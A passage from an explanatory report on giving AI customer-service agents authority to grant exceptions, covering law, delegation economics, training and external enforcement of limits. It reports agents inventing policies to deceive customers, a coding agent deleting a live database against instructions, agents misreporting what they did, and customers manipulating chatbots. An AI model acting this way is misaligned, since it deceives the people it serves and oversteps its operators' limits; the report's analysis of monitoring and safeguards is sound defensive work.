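In most lies, the agent invented a policy, such as a rule against refunding opened packages. Agents did not lie more often to customers who trusted them, but those customers believed more of the lies. Among the 11 models that lied most readily under financial pressure, lies succeeded about 18% of the time with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones.

The customers were simulated, so the success rates are weak evidence about real people. The count also includes some conversations in which the agent invented a fee or a deadline but did mention the option the customer was entitled to. Excluding these conversations reduced the average rate from 21.9% to 14.7% in the 15 models with saved conversations.

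That is still a serious problem for a company that gives an agent both a savings target and discretion. A customer who hears "I can't refund your card, but as a gesture I can offer you store credit" may think she has received an exception, when the agent has withheld a refund she was owed. She can't easily tell, because an agent that may depart from the policy has less reason to quote it. A company can lower the risk by keeping savings targets out of the agent's instructions and having it state what the customer is entitled to before it offers anything else.

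### Whether a company must keep its agent's promises

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline had to pay for a concession that its policy did not allow, because its chatbot had told a customer that the concession was available. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the request.

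In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812, including $651 in damages for the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare.

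The *Moffatt* decision is less sweeping than many people have assumed. In a message to other lawyers, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), and Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court. The lawyer Barry Sookman describes it as an incremental step beyond earlier law on automated tools (Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*).

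The ruling also rested on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and lose money as a result. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had made a contract or had authority to change the fare. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly might argue that it had not been careless. The chatbot also misdescribed the policy, whereas an agent that grants an exception may describe the policy correctly and promise to depart from it.

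Courts usually decide whether a company must honour such a promise by looking at authority. An employee has actual authority to do what her employer has allowed. She has apparent authority to do something if her employer's conduct leads customers to reasonably believe she may do it. A shop that puts a clerk behind the returns desk normally can't escape her promise to take back a coat by producing a private memo that forbade it.

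Software is not a legal person, so it can't be an agent in the legal sense, but courts can reach a similar result by treating it as the company's tool. Most American states have adopted a model law from 1999, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. On this approach, a limit that customers can see protects the company better than one hidden in the agent's instructions, which gives little protection against a customer who had no reason to suspect it.

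However, customers can't enforce everything an agent agrees to. In December 2023 a man persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 and to call the offer legally binding. The dealer did not hand over the car, and no court ruled on the deal. He would probably have lost, because someone who knows that an offer is a mistake usually can't hold the other side to it. A company can also undo a bargain it was deceived into making, so the reporter who forged the vending machine's board documents would have had a weak claim to free stock.

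An agent's promise of a favour may not be legally binding. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a promise generally binds only if the other person gives something in return, or relies on it in a way that would make it unfair to break. If the coat shop's agent promises a customer a refund on day 33 and the shop cancels it an hour later, she may have lost nothing by relying on the promise. She has a much better case if the agent tells her on day 25 that she can wait until day 40, and she does.

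A company might try to avoid responsibility by writing in its terms that nothing its AI agent says is binding. Air Canada pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't consider whether they would have helped. Such a clause may fail in the European Union, where the 1993 directive on unfair terms lists as potentially unfair any term that limits a seller's duty to respect commitments its agents have made.

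### Discrimination law and favours

A shop that accepts one customer's late return does not normally have to accept everyone's. But the law can still forbid the shop from refusing a customer this favour because of her race. In the United States, a federal law from 1866 guarantees people of all races equal treatment in making contracts, and since 1991 it has explicitly covered the benefits and privileges of a contract. Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids businesses from discriminating in how they provide a service, including when they grant favours such as a free bus ride.

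The laws differ over unintended bias. The American law of 1866 covers only intentional discrimination, so it is hard to apply to a model that responds worse to a dialect when nobody intended it to. British and EU law also forbid indirect discrimination, where a practice that looks neutral puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage and the company can't justify it. Using an agent that often misunderstood African American or Singaporean English could plausibly count as indirect discrimination. Audit evidence would help a customer prove it, and a company that had never tested its agent would find it harder to defend itself.

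Customers sometimes have a legal right to what looks like a favour. American law requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers, and British law imposes a similar duty. If the woman with the late coat was in hospital because of a disability, the shop may have to consider extending the deadline. An agent that treats her request as one for a favour, and refuses because she has already had one exception this year, could break the law even while following its instructions.

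### The right to reach a person

Customers who get a bad answer from an AI agent have a right to talk to a human in some countries and industries but not in others.

EU law gives customers no general right to deal with a person. Its data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and usually lets people ask for human intervention. This can cover refusing someone a loan, but almost certainly not refusing to take back a coat. Under a 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance, consumers dealing with a chatbot have had a right since June 2026 to human intervention before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. The EU's AI Act requires that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, but it doesn't require the company to provide a person instead.

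Spain has gone further than the EU with a customer service law it passed in December 2025. Large companies and providers of basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms may not rely on automated answering alone, and must let customers speak to a person if they ask. Companies have until late December 2026 to comply.

The United States has mostly dealt with the question one industry at a time. A 2024 aviation law requires airlines to give customers free access to a live agent at any hour, by phone, chat or text message. Some states, including Maine and Utah, have rules about telling customers they are talking to software, which is a weaker protection than access to a person. In July 2025, senators from both parties introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to disclose their use of AI and transfer customers to a person in the United States on request.

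None of these rules requires that the person be able to make an exception. A company could comply by connecting the customer to a clerk who reads out the same 30-day policy. If the AI agent can accept a late return and the clerk can't, the customer may do worse by insisting on a human.

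## How much exception authority to give

A company that lets its AI agent make exceptions has to decide how many the agent may make and how much they may cost. It can make that decision easier by turning some exceptions into rules first. The coat shop could add a rule for the hospital cases to its returns policy, or leave the agent to judge each one.

### Writing a rule or judging each case

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two approaches in law. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answers in advance. Standards, such as "within a reasonable time", cost more to apply, because people have to work out what they require in each case. A rule therefore makes more sense when similar cases come up often, since a shop pays to write it once but would pay to apply a standard every time.

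With a cheap model, a rule could take many more returns to pay for itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that managers spend $2,000 worth of time writing a good rule about hospital stays. If a clerk's time costs 50 cents per return with the rule and $4 without it, the rule pays for itself after about 570 returns. If a model can apply the rule for 5 cents or judge the return without it for 10 cents, the rule takes 40,000 returns to pay for itself.

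But mistakes cost money too. If the model gets five more returns in every hundred wrong without a rule, and each mistake costs $30, that adds an average of $1.50 per decision. The rule then pays for itself after about 1,300 returns. Once judging a case costs almost nothing, a company should choose between a rule and discretion mainly by comparing the mistakes each would cause.

Cheap models may be accurate enough for easy cases. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that even small, fast models reliably tracked people's judgements about whether someone had broken a rule, and that these judgements depended on both the rule's wording and its purpose. However, the study used written scenarios and did not test the models on customers who lie to get refunds.

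Kaplow also considered what people know before they act. A customer in hospital on day 25 knows what a 30-day limit means and can ask her sister to return the coat. If the limit were "a reasonable time", she couldn't be sure what it meant until the shop decided. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that standards become more attractive as computers get better at predicting how they will apply. Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect machines to turn broad goals into specific commands, which they call micro-directives. The shop's agent could similarly tell the customer on day 25 that she has until day 40.

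Dishonest customers benefit from this predictability too. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, studied states that choose not to enforce their laws because enforcement is expensive. When a state stops enforcing a rule, people can tell fairly clearly how far they can break it, but they are less sure when it stops enforcing a standard, and some keep obeying. An agent that tells anyone how it would decide any case removes much of that useful doubt.

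### A cap on each payment

A company can cap how much its agent may spend on each case it leaves to the agent's judgement. Economists have studied this kind of problem since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. An employer wants to use what an employee knows, but their goals differ slightly. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that the employer should let the employee choose freely within a range when their goals are similar enough.

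Suppose the coat shop lets its agent compensate customers whose deliveries went wrong. Customers deserve anything from $0 to $100, and every amount is equally likely. The agent can tell exactly what each customer deserves but always aims to pay $10 more. The shop wants the lowest average squared error, so a $20 error counts four times as much as a $10 error, and overpaying counts as much as underpaying.

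Call the cap c and the overpayment b. The agent pays b too much to everyone who deserves less than c − b, and pays exactly c to everyone else. A small change in the cap affects only the customers who get exactly c. When several people get the same payment, the squared error is lowest if the payment equals the average amount they deserve. These customers deserve between c − b and 100, so the best cap satisfies

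c = ((c − b) + 100) / 2

which gives c = 100 − b. For an agent that overpays by $10, the best cap is $90, and it affects only customers who deserve more than $80.

The table compares this with no cap and with a flat $50 for everyone. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Agent overpays by | Best cap | Typical error with the best cap | Typical error with no cap | Typical error if everyone gets $50 |
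|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | $9 | $10 | $29 |
| $30 | $70 | $23 | $30 | $29 |
| $50 | $50 | $29 | $50 | $29 |

If the agent overpays by only $10, the cap makes little difference, and nearly all the benefit comes from letting the agent use its judgment. If it overpays by $30, the cap matters more, because without it the agent would do slightly worse than a flat payment. If it overpays by $50, the cap applies to every customer and they all get $50, so the agent's discretion adds no benefit.

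The shop could instead deduct $10 from whatever the agent proposes. Human staff would soon learn to propose $10 more, but a model that doesn't know about the deduction might not. A company that finds a steady overpayment may therefore do better to deduct it than to cap payments. It could measure the overpayment by comparing the agent's payments with those of a staff panel. An agent trying to save money may pay too little, in which case the shop needs a minimum payment. By the same reasoning, the best minimum is $10 if the agent underpays by $10.

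The best arrangement also depends on how much customers usually deserve. Most real complaints are probably small. Alonso and Matouschek's earlier paper, *Relational Delegation* (2004), covers the case where small amounts are much more common than large ones. Under their formula, if customers deserve about $19 on average, the shop should stop giving the agent discretion and pay everyone $19 once the agent overpays by more than about $20. When every amount was equally likely, discretion was useful until the overpayment reached $50.

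Sometimes a short list of fixed amounts works better than a cap. Suppose every customer deserves either $40 for a late parcel or $90 for a lost one, and the agent wants to overpay by $10. It would like to pay $50 for a late parcel and $100 for a lost one. If it may pay only $40 or $90, it will pick the closer amount each time and pay everyone correctly. If it may pay anything up to $90, it will pay $50 for a late parcel. Jia (2026) uses a similar example in *Random Cap* to show that the best rule depends on the mix of cases.

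Jia also proves that an employer who knows only the average case can best protect itself against bad surprises by drawing the cap at random and telling the employee what it is. A shop that did this would struggle to justify giving two customers different amounts for the same complaint. It also has less need for a random cap, since it can look at past complaints to see how much customers usually deserve. Once the employer knows the mix of cases, a random cap is no better than the best fixed one.

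### When customers lie

These calculations assume that the agent knows what each customer deserves. A liar who deserves nothing can tell whatever story pays the most and collect the full cap. If a share s of requests come from liars like this, and the agent believes them all, the best cap solves

(1 − s) × ((100 − c)² − b²) / 100 = 2sc

The left side is what the shop gains with honest customers by raising the cap slightly, and the right side is the extra harm from liars. For an agent that overpays by $10, the best cap falls from $90 to about $71 if one request in twenty is a lie, and to about $62 if one in ten is. A few liars therefore lower the best cap about as much as a far larger overpayment by the agent would. The lower cap also hurts honest customers with serious complaints, since someone who deserves $100 gets about $62 when one request in ten is a lie.

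The cap must also be based on something the customer doesn't control. Ng and colleagues told agents handling simulated complaints that they could refund up to the price paid and compensate a loss up to the amount the customer claimed. The shop's records establish the price, but a customer can claim a loss of any size. The limit on compensation protected the company only because the agent also had to find support for the payment in the record.

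Lying can also make exceptions unprofitable altogether. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent gets 3,000 requests for exceptions a month, 2,400 of them deserving. Each exception costs the shop $30, and a deserved one earns $50 in goodwill, for a net gain of $20. The agent grants 90% of the deserving requests, which earns $43,200, and 15% of the other 600, which loses $2,700, leaving $40,500. Granting every request would have earned $30,000, so the agent's judgement is worth $10,500 a month.

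The $43,200 disappears if the agent makes 1,440 undeserved exceptions a month. At a 15% success rate, that would take 9,600 undeserving requests instead of 600. If manipulation raises the success rate to 60%, it would take only 2,400.

In general, if the agent grants a fraction h of deserving requests, each worth g, and a fraction f of undeserving ones, each costing c, it breaks even when there are

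hg / (fc)

undeserving requests for every deserving one. With the original figures that is four, and at a 60% success rate it is one.

Liars could reach a 60% success rate by asking repeatedly, even though the models in TACT-Bench took forbidden actions in only 17% of conversations on average. A liar who has a 15% chance each time and tries up to six times has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. If 2,400 liars did this, they would get about 1,500 exceptions, enough to cancel the gain. A shop that recognises repeat requests and upholds its first refusal can keep each liar's chance of success at 15%.

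The shop could notice the problem without knowing how many people are lying, by checking the facts behind a few hundred exceptions each month. With these figures, exceptions lose money when more than 40% of them are undeserved, whether because more people lie or because they lie better. The original share is 4%, and the shop could reduce the agent's authority well before the share gets close to 40%.

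Low caps can make shops too relaxed about checking claims. Xie and colleagues list as a risk an agent that learns from past small refunds to approve every dispute under 15 or 20 yuan (about $2 to $3) without investigating. This makes sense for a single claim, because an investigation would probably cost more than the refund, but customers who find out can make a small claim on every order.

### A monthly budget

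A company can also cap what the agent spends on all customers together. In economic theory, this can make payments more accurate as well as limit losses. Suppose the agent that overpays by $50, whose judgement added nothing under a cap on each payment, must divide exactly $100 between two customers. It can't overpay both by $50, so it gives more to the one who deserves more. The typical error falls from $29 to about $20. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, proves that fixing the total like this is the best arrangement when the agent's bias is this large.

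The benefit grows with the number of customers. If the agent divides $5,000 among 100 of them, the typical error is only about $3. *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016) found that caps of this kind work almost perfectly when there are many independent decisions. A budget may also suit a company that doesn't know how its model is biased, perhaps because the model has just changed. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) found that when an employer is unsure what its employees want, budgets, rankings or quotas can give the employer the best protection against the worst case.

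Customers arrive one at a time, so an agent can't compare today's request with one it will get next week. A shop could hold non-urgent requests and decide them together at the end of each day.

Lying is a bigger problem, because comparing customers helps whoever has the best story. A customer who falsely claims he had surgery can be favored over one who truthfully says she had flu. If the total available for exceptions is fixed, whatever the liar gets leaves less for honest customers.

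Suppose the shop from the last example sets a monthly budget of $67,500, which covers the 2,250 exceptions its agent makes in a normal month. Then a story that persuades the agent spreads online, and undeserving requests jump to 24,000. Without a budget, the agent would make 3,600 undeserved exceptions, and the shop would lose $64,800 that month after counting the goodwill from honest customers. With the budget, the money would run out around day 12, and the shop would lose about $25,300.

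That is a much smaller loss, but honest customers get only about 840 exceptions instead of 2,160. Those who ask after day 12 get nothing, however good their reasons. If honest and dishonest requests arrive evenly through the month, a first-come, first-served budget reduces the gains and the losses in the same proportion, so it can't make a losing month profitable. Cheats who know when the budget resets can do more damage by asking first.

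Dividing the budget into daily amounts would at least leave some money for customers who ask late in the month. The shop could also split the budget by type of evidence, for example by setting aside $50,000 for reasons that its own records support, such as a customer's first late return in five years, and $17,500 for stories it can't check. Liars could then use up only the smaller amount, but an honest customer whose reason leaves no record would have to compete with them for it.

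### Training an agent to spend less

A company can also train its agent to be careful with money. If it trains or rewards the agent only for satisfying customers, the agent will probably give too much away. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a test of this. The agent's memory records that refunds led to high satisfaction 99.5% of the time, while explaining the policy did so 2.0% of the time. When a customer then asks what the exchange policy is, an agent that trusts its memory has good reason to offer her a refund she didn't ask for.

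Researchers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained models to weigh customer satisfaction against cost (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*). They simulated Meituan customers complaining about late, damaged or missing food. The agent could include a voucher in any reply, but the researchers wanted it to issue vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score rewarded the agent for the customer's final satisfaction and for handling each step properly, and subtracted a penalty for each voucher. Training raised the penalty when the agent issued more vouchers than the target and lowered it when the agent issued fewer, until the agent stayed near the target.

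These are the results with the more difficult mix of customers.

| Agent | Conversations with a voucher | Customer satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 93.3% | 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.7% | 1.96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0% | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no extra training | 37.9% | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to imitate good conversations | 45.0% | 2.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with the voucher penalty | 27.5% | 3.05 |

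The trained agent gave out the fewest vouchers and had the most satisfied customers. The same model became more generous when it imitated good conversations, perhaps because it also copied human staff's habit of giving in early. The comparison with the larger models is a little unfair because Gao and colleagues had not trained them for this job. Those larger models are also now old.

Issuing more vouchers didn't raise satisfaction, even for the same model. Removing the penalty while training a smaller version increased the share of conversations with a voucher from 30.8% to 38.8%, but satisfaction was slightly lower, at 2.60 instead of 2.74. A penalty that stayed fixed throughout training reduced the voucher share to 24.6% and satisfaction to 2.52. These differences are small for a test with 80 simulated customers, repeated three times. One sample conversation suggests how an agent can satisfy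 a customer without a voucher. The customer's chocolate pudding had arrived cold, and he or she only wanted the restaurant to know, so the agent promised to tell it.

However, the researchers counted how many vouchers the agent issued, not how many customers deserved them. An agent could meet the 30% target by compensating whoever complained most, because a voucher may raise their satisfaction the most. In another conversation, the agent issued a voucher after accepting a photograph of a crepe with no visible steam as evidence that it had arrived cold. Nearly any customer whose crepe arrived hot could take the same photograph ten minutes later.

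A shop could use the same method with a better score. It would simulate both honest customers and liars, so that it knew the facts of every case, then add $20 to the score for each deserved exception and subtract $30 for each undeserved one. The shop would still need a firm limit outside the model, because training affects only what the agent tends to do. The smaller model was trained with a 30% limit but issued vouchers in 34.6% of conversations with the easier customers.

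### Why the calculation fails for identity checks

Exceptions for late returns lose the shop money only if more than 40% of them are undeserved. The limit is much lower when customers ask to skip an identity check. In the earlier example, helping a real owner back into her account was worth $20 and letting in an impostor cost $5,000, so these exceptions lose money if more than about one in 250 goes to an impostor.

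The shop would find it hard to show that its agent is that accurate. If it checked 400 past exceptions and found no impostors, the true share of impostors could still plausibly be as high as 0.75%. At that rate, impostors would cost the shop about $37 per exception, nearly twice what it gains by helping an owner. It would need to check about 750 exceptions and find no impostors to be reasonably confident of breaking even.

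The $5,000 figure is itself a guess, because thieves prefer valuable accounts and the worst losses may be so rare that the shop's records contain none. If one impostor could cost $1 million, the shop would need about 150,000 exceptions in a row without an impostor. By then thieves would probably have changed their methods, so the old results would be little help in judging the next request.

A limit of ten exceptions a month gives no more protection here than a spending cap does, because a thief needs only one.

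The calculation also sets the shop's gains against other people's losses. The shop can reasonably risk its own money to win the goodwill of honest customers, but the owner of a stolen account never agreed to the risk. A net gain for the shop would therefore not be a good reason to let its agent skip the check.

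## Keeping an agent within its limits

A spending cap or a ban on skipping identity checks protects the shop only if the agent can't break it. A customer who can talk a model into an exception may also talk it into a bigger one than the shop allows. It is safer to have the model propose an exception and have other software check it against the limits and make any payment.

### From request to payment

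Suppose a customer tells the coat shop's agent on day 33 that she was in hospital when the return window closed. The model looks up her order, asks when she was in hospital and works out that the dates cover the deadline. Its tools let it propose a late refund but not pay one. The proposal contains the order number, the rule the shop would waive, the kind of reason and what the customer said.

A separate program, which the customer can't talk to, then makes four checks.

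| Check | Where the program looks | The day-33 return | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the shop allow this kind of exception? | The shop's list of permitted exceptions | Late return for a medical reason, which is on the list | Refuse |
| Is the amount within the limit? | The price on the order | $55, with a limit of $60 | Escalate |
| Has the customer had an exception recently? | The log of past exceptions | None in five years | Escalate |
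| Is there enough money in the budget? | The running total for the day | $140 left | Hold until tomorrow |

The program takes the price from the order, so the customer can't get a larger refund by convincing the model that the coat cost $200. Since the return passes every check, the program sends her a postage label and pays once warehouse staff confirm that the coat has arrived unworn. It sets aside the $55 as soon as it approves the return. Otherwise, refunds from ten simultaneous chats could all draw on the same $140.

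The limits should apply to the whole order, or an agent could refund $180 in three payments of $60. Store credit and discounts should come out of the same budget as refunds, because when Project Vend's AI manager cut discounts, refunds and credits rose. Rules like these don't take much code. *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses the shop policy from τ²-bench as 17 rules in 97 lines, including one that limits each order to one exchange.

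If the list of permitted exceptions contains only named reasons, such as a hospital stay, the agent is just applying a more detailed returns policy. A shop that also wants the agent to help with reasons nobody foresaw, such as the flooded road, needs an entry for "other", probably with a lower limit.

When the program rejects a proposal, it can give the model the reason, so that the model can offer something the shop allows. But the model might resubmit the same request under a different category. The shop can prevent this by having the program consider only one proposal per order and send any others to staff.

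Escalated proposals wait for a person, so the shop needs enough staff to answer them. In some places the law will set a deadline. From 1 January 2027, a Californian business whose customer is stuck with a chatbot must try to reach a person within 15 minutes or call the customer back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### Why instructions are a weak limit

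The shop could instead give the model a tool that refunds any amount and write "never refund more than $60 on a late return" in its instructions. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the company is only asking the model to comply. One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that deleted a live database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

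Baracaldo chooses how to enforce a policy based on how precise it is. No program can reliably enforce a vague aim such as "don't flatter the user", so training or instructing the model is the best a company can do. A refund limit is precise enough for ordinary code to enforce, so a company that leaves it to the model gives up a guarantee it could easily have had. It still makes sense to tell the model about the limit so that it doesn't promise customers too much.

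Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured the difference on 50 corrected tasks from the simulated airline. They first gave the models the policy only as instructions. In 52% of the tasks, GPT-4o broke at least one rule that code could have enforced. GPT-5 did so in 20%, and in another 10% the researchers couldn't tell whether it had. They then built the rules into the airline's tools. For example, the cancellation tool had needed only a ticket number, but the new version also checked that the ticket belonged to the customer. Violations of these rules fell to zero because the tools rejected any action that broke them.

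The study found no sign that the checks made agents less able to help customers. GPT-4o completed 48% of the tasks with the checks and 36% without them, while GPT-5 completed 70% with them and 68% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show a clear benefit either. Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent that gets an error message can try something permitted, whereas one whose mistake goes through has already failed.

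Both models are old, and newer ones probably break fewer written rules. But even if a shop's model broke the refund limit 1% of the time, 50,000 requests a year would lead to 500 violations, and dishonest customers would try to find out what caused them.

### A commercial version

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a system of this kind, released for general use in March 2026. Its tutorial, *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, sets up a refund tool with a single rule, which permits refunds under $1,000. The agent can reach the tool only through a gateway, which checks every request against the company's rules and logs each decision. The gateway blocks anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it. In the tutorial's tests, the gateway allows a $500 refund and blocks one for $2,000.

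A rule like this checks only the refund amount, so the reason for the request makes no difference. Another AWS example tests a $750 refund request with the reason "Defective product", and the expected result is a refusal.

But the rule can't check whether the amount is right. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can use only the requester's identity and the details entered into the tool. In the tutorial, the only detail is the amount. An agent could therefore refund $900 for a $55 coat, or refund $900 three times, without breaking the rule. The gateway can't check the price of the coat, how many exceptions the customer has had or how much of the day's budget is left, so the shop would have to build those checks into the refund tool.

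The gateway also can't limit money that the agent gives away by another route. If the shop connects a store-credit tool directly to the agent, the $1,000 limit doesn't apply to credit issued with that tool.

### What software checks miss

Hong and colleagues judged that code could enforce 42 of the 51 relevant rules in the τ²-bench policy they studied. The other nine included rules about inventing information, following steps in the right order and using common sense. For example, an agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and customers can ask in many ways. A program that blocked compensation until the customer's message was exactly the word "compensation" would fail a customer who wrote, "I'd like something for my trouble."

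The shop has the same problem with "only if the story is true". Software can't enforce that, but it can require the customer to upload a discharge letter, though a forged letter would also pass. Software can still check parts of a story, such as whether the dates cover the deadline, and the warehouse can check the coat's condition. The shop has to take the rest on trust, up to the limit it has set.

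Sometimes an agent lacks a decisive fact that the company knows. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested this with office tasks. In one, a user asked an agent to send everything in a folder to a new engineer. One file, harmlessly named "Team Reference Sheet", contained pay information that only managers and the personnel department were allowed to see, but nothing the agent could read indicated this.

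Five models each tried 60 such tasks and broke the company's policy in 90% to 98% of them. When the researchers added the general rules to the models' instructions, without the hidden facts, the average violation rate fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, though it ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. Every task contained a trap, and the instructions told the models to get things done without unnecessary questions, so these rates don't estimate how often agents make such mistakes at work.

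Wu and Gong also built a checking program, Sentinel, that could see the hidden records. On the original runs, it caught 267 of the 304 violations and wrongly blocked 5 of the 295 runs that broke no rule. In a separate simulation, it caught every violation when the records were complete, 87% when a random tenth were missing, and 52% when half were missing. So even a well-written check needs complete and current records.

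A coat shop's agent may also be unable to see relevant facts. The customer may already have got her money back through her bank, or the shop's fraud team may be investigating her account. The agent would see only an ordinary late return and propose a refund. The checking program should look up these facts, but it can escalate the case without showing them to the model, which a customer might coax into revealing them.

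### Software, a second model or a person

A proposal that passes the fixed checks may still be a bad idea. The shop could have a person look at each one, but people who approve a lot of requests tend to stop reading them.

Some of the best evidence on human approval comes from programming, where AI agents ask users for permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. But the software company Hyrax reports that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they stopped only 143 of 1,053, or 14%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89%, and its performance didn't decline. But Anthropic sells the classifier as part of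 its product, and a clerk reviewing refunds may be more careful than a programmer who wants to get on with her work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern among people who review code written by AI agents. Over time they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which fits habit better than the possibility that they had learned the agents were reliable.

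What reviewers see also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the user was approving. By contrast, Hyrax reports that Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent shows them. Users see fewer plans than approval requests, and a plan gives them something to think about.

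A shop should therefore send its staff few proposals and make each one easy to judge. The clerk should see the rule in question, the facts the software has confirmed and the claims nobody has checked, rather than a fluent summary by the model that proposed the exception. The shop also needs to test the clerk by mixing in some invented proposals that any attentive clerk would refuse. Without such a test, a clerk who approves every proposal can seem competent, because she is right 95% of the time if ten of every 200 are undeserved.

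A second model doesn't get tired, and it can read the whole conversation, which fixed software can't usefully do. But it can be fooled by the same false story as the first. Baracaldo advises companies against using a model to guard itself, and Project Vend's manager illustrates the risk. The second model in TACT-Bench did better with a written checklist, though it also blocked some honest customers. Using a different company's model should make shared mistakes less likely, but the shop would have to test this.

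For every proposal, software should enforce all the limits that the shop can state precisely. A second model can then compare the proposal with the conversation, for instance to check that the customer did mention a hospital. Staff can decide the few cases that are large or unusual, or where the agent and the second model disagree. Neither model should be able to approve something the software has refused.

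Occasionally the limit will be wrong for a case. Baracaldo mentions hospitals' "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the records of a patient who isn't hers. The shop could likewise let a manager go over the $60 limit, as long as she gives her name and a reason and someone else reviews the decision afterwards. The agent can ask her to go over the limit but can't do so itself.

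### Testing the agent before launch

The shop can test the checking program without a model by sending it proposals for $60 and $60.01. The agent needs a different kind of test, because it may answer the same customer differently each time.

Pairs of honest and dishonest requests are a good start for testing an agent. In TACT-Bench, the honest customers asked for things the policy allowed, but testing an agent that can make exceptions also requires honest customers who deserve one. Two simulated customers could both say they were in hospital. One was there when the return window closed, while the other came home on day 10, before it closed, and admits this only if the agent asks for dates. An agent that treats them alike either didn't ask for the dates or didn't take them into account.

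The shop should run each test many times. If an agent wrongly grants a request 5% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of catching it, and sixty have a 95% chance. Hong and colleagues paid about $80 to run a whole set of tests once, so sixty runs at that price would cost about $4,800.

The shop also has to look at how the agent reached each result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined successful runs from the original τ-bench and disqualified those in which the agent had, for example, broken or misstated the policy, invented data or claimed to have done something it hadn't. This removed 27% to 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the domain. In the simulated shop, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and the share of tasks it completed in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%. GPT-5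 also judged the runs, but when the researchers read all 131 disqualified airline runs, they agreed with its judgments about 94% to 95% of the time.

An agent that misstates a fee but charges the right one does less harm than one that skips an eligibility check. Cao and colleagues counted both as faults, but a shop should record them separately.

The simulated airline test had faults of its own. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, some answer keys included certificates for customers who didn't qualify for them, and some tasks asked for changes that were impossible because the dates had passed. The highest score on Princeton's leaderboards is 58.8% for the full set of tasks and 83.1% for the 26 tasks in the cleaned set. Cao and colleagues also found that the simulated customer sometimes agreed to a change and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent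 could make the change. This occasionally turned a failure into a success.

A shop that writes its own tests will make similar mistakes. It can catch many of them by having two people work out each answer separately, and by rereading any test that every good model fails. Cases its staff can't agree on shouldn't count towards the pass mark.

### Checking what the agent did

After launch, someone has to review real cases, and the final message to the customer is a poor guide to whether the agent followed the rules. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows this with a simulated refund desk, introducing one fault at a time into correct runs. In one example, the agent pays a correct refund without the required eligibility check, and the customer gets the same money and the same message as if the check had been done.

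A model given only the request and the final reply could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. A shop that tests a reviewer only on faulty runs could easily mistake frequent flagging for an ability to detect faults.

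The reviewer raised no false alarms in 100 cases, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one real case in twenty had a fault, nearly half of the reviewer's warnings could be false.

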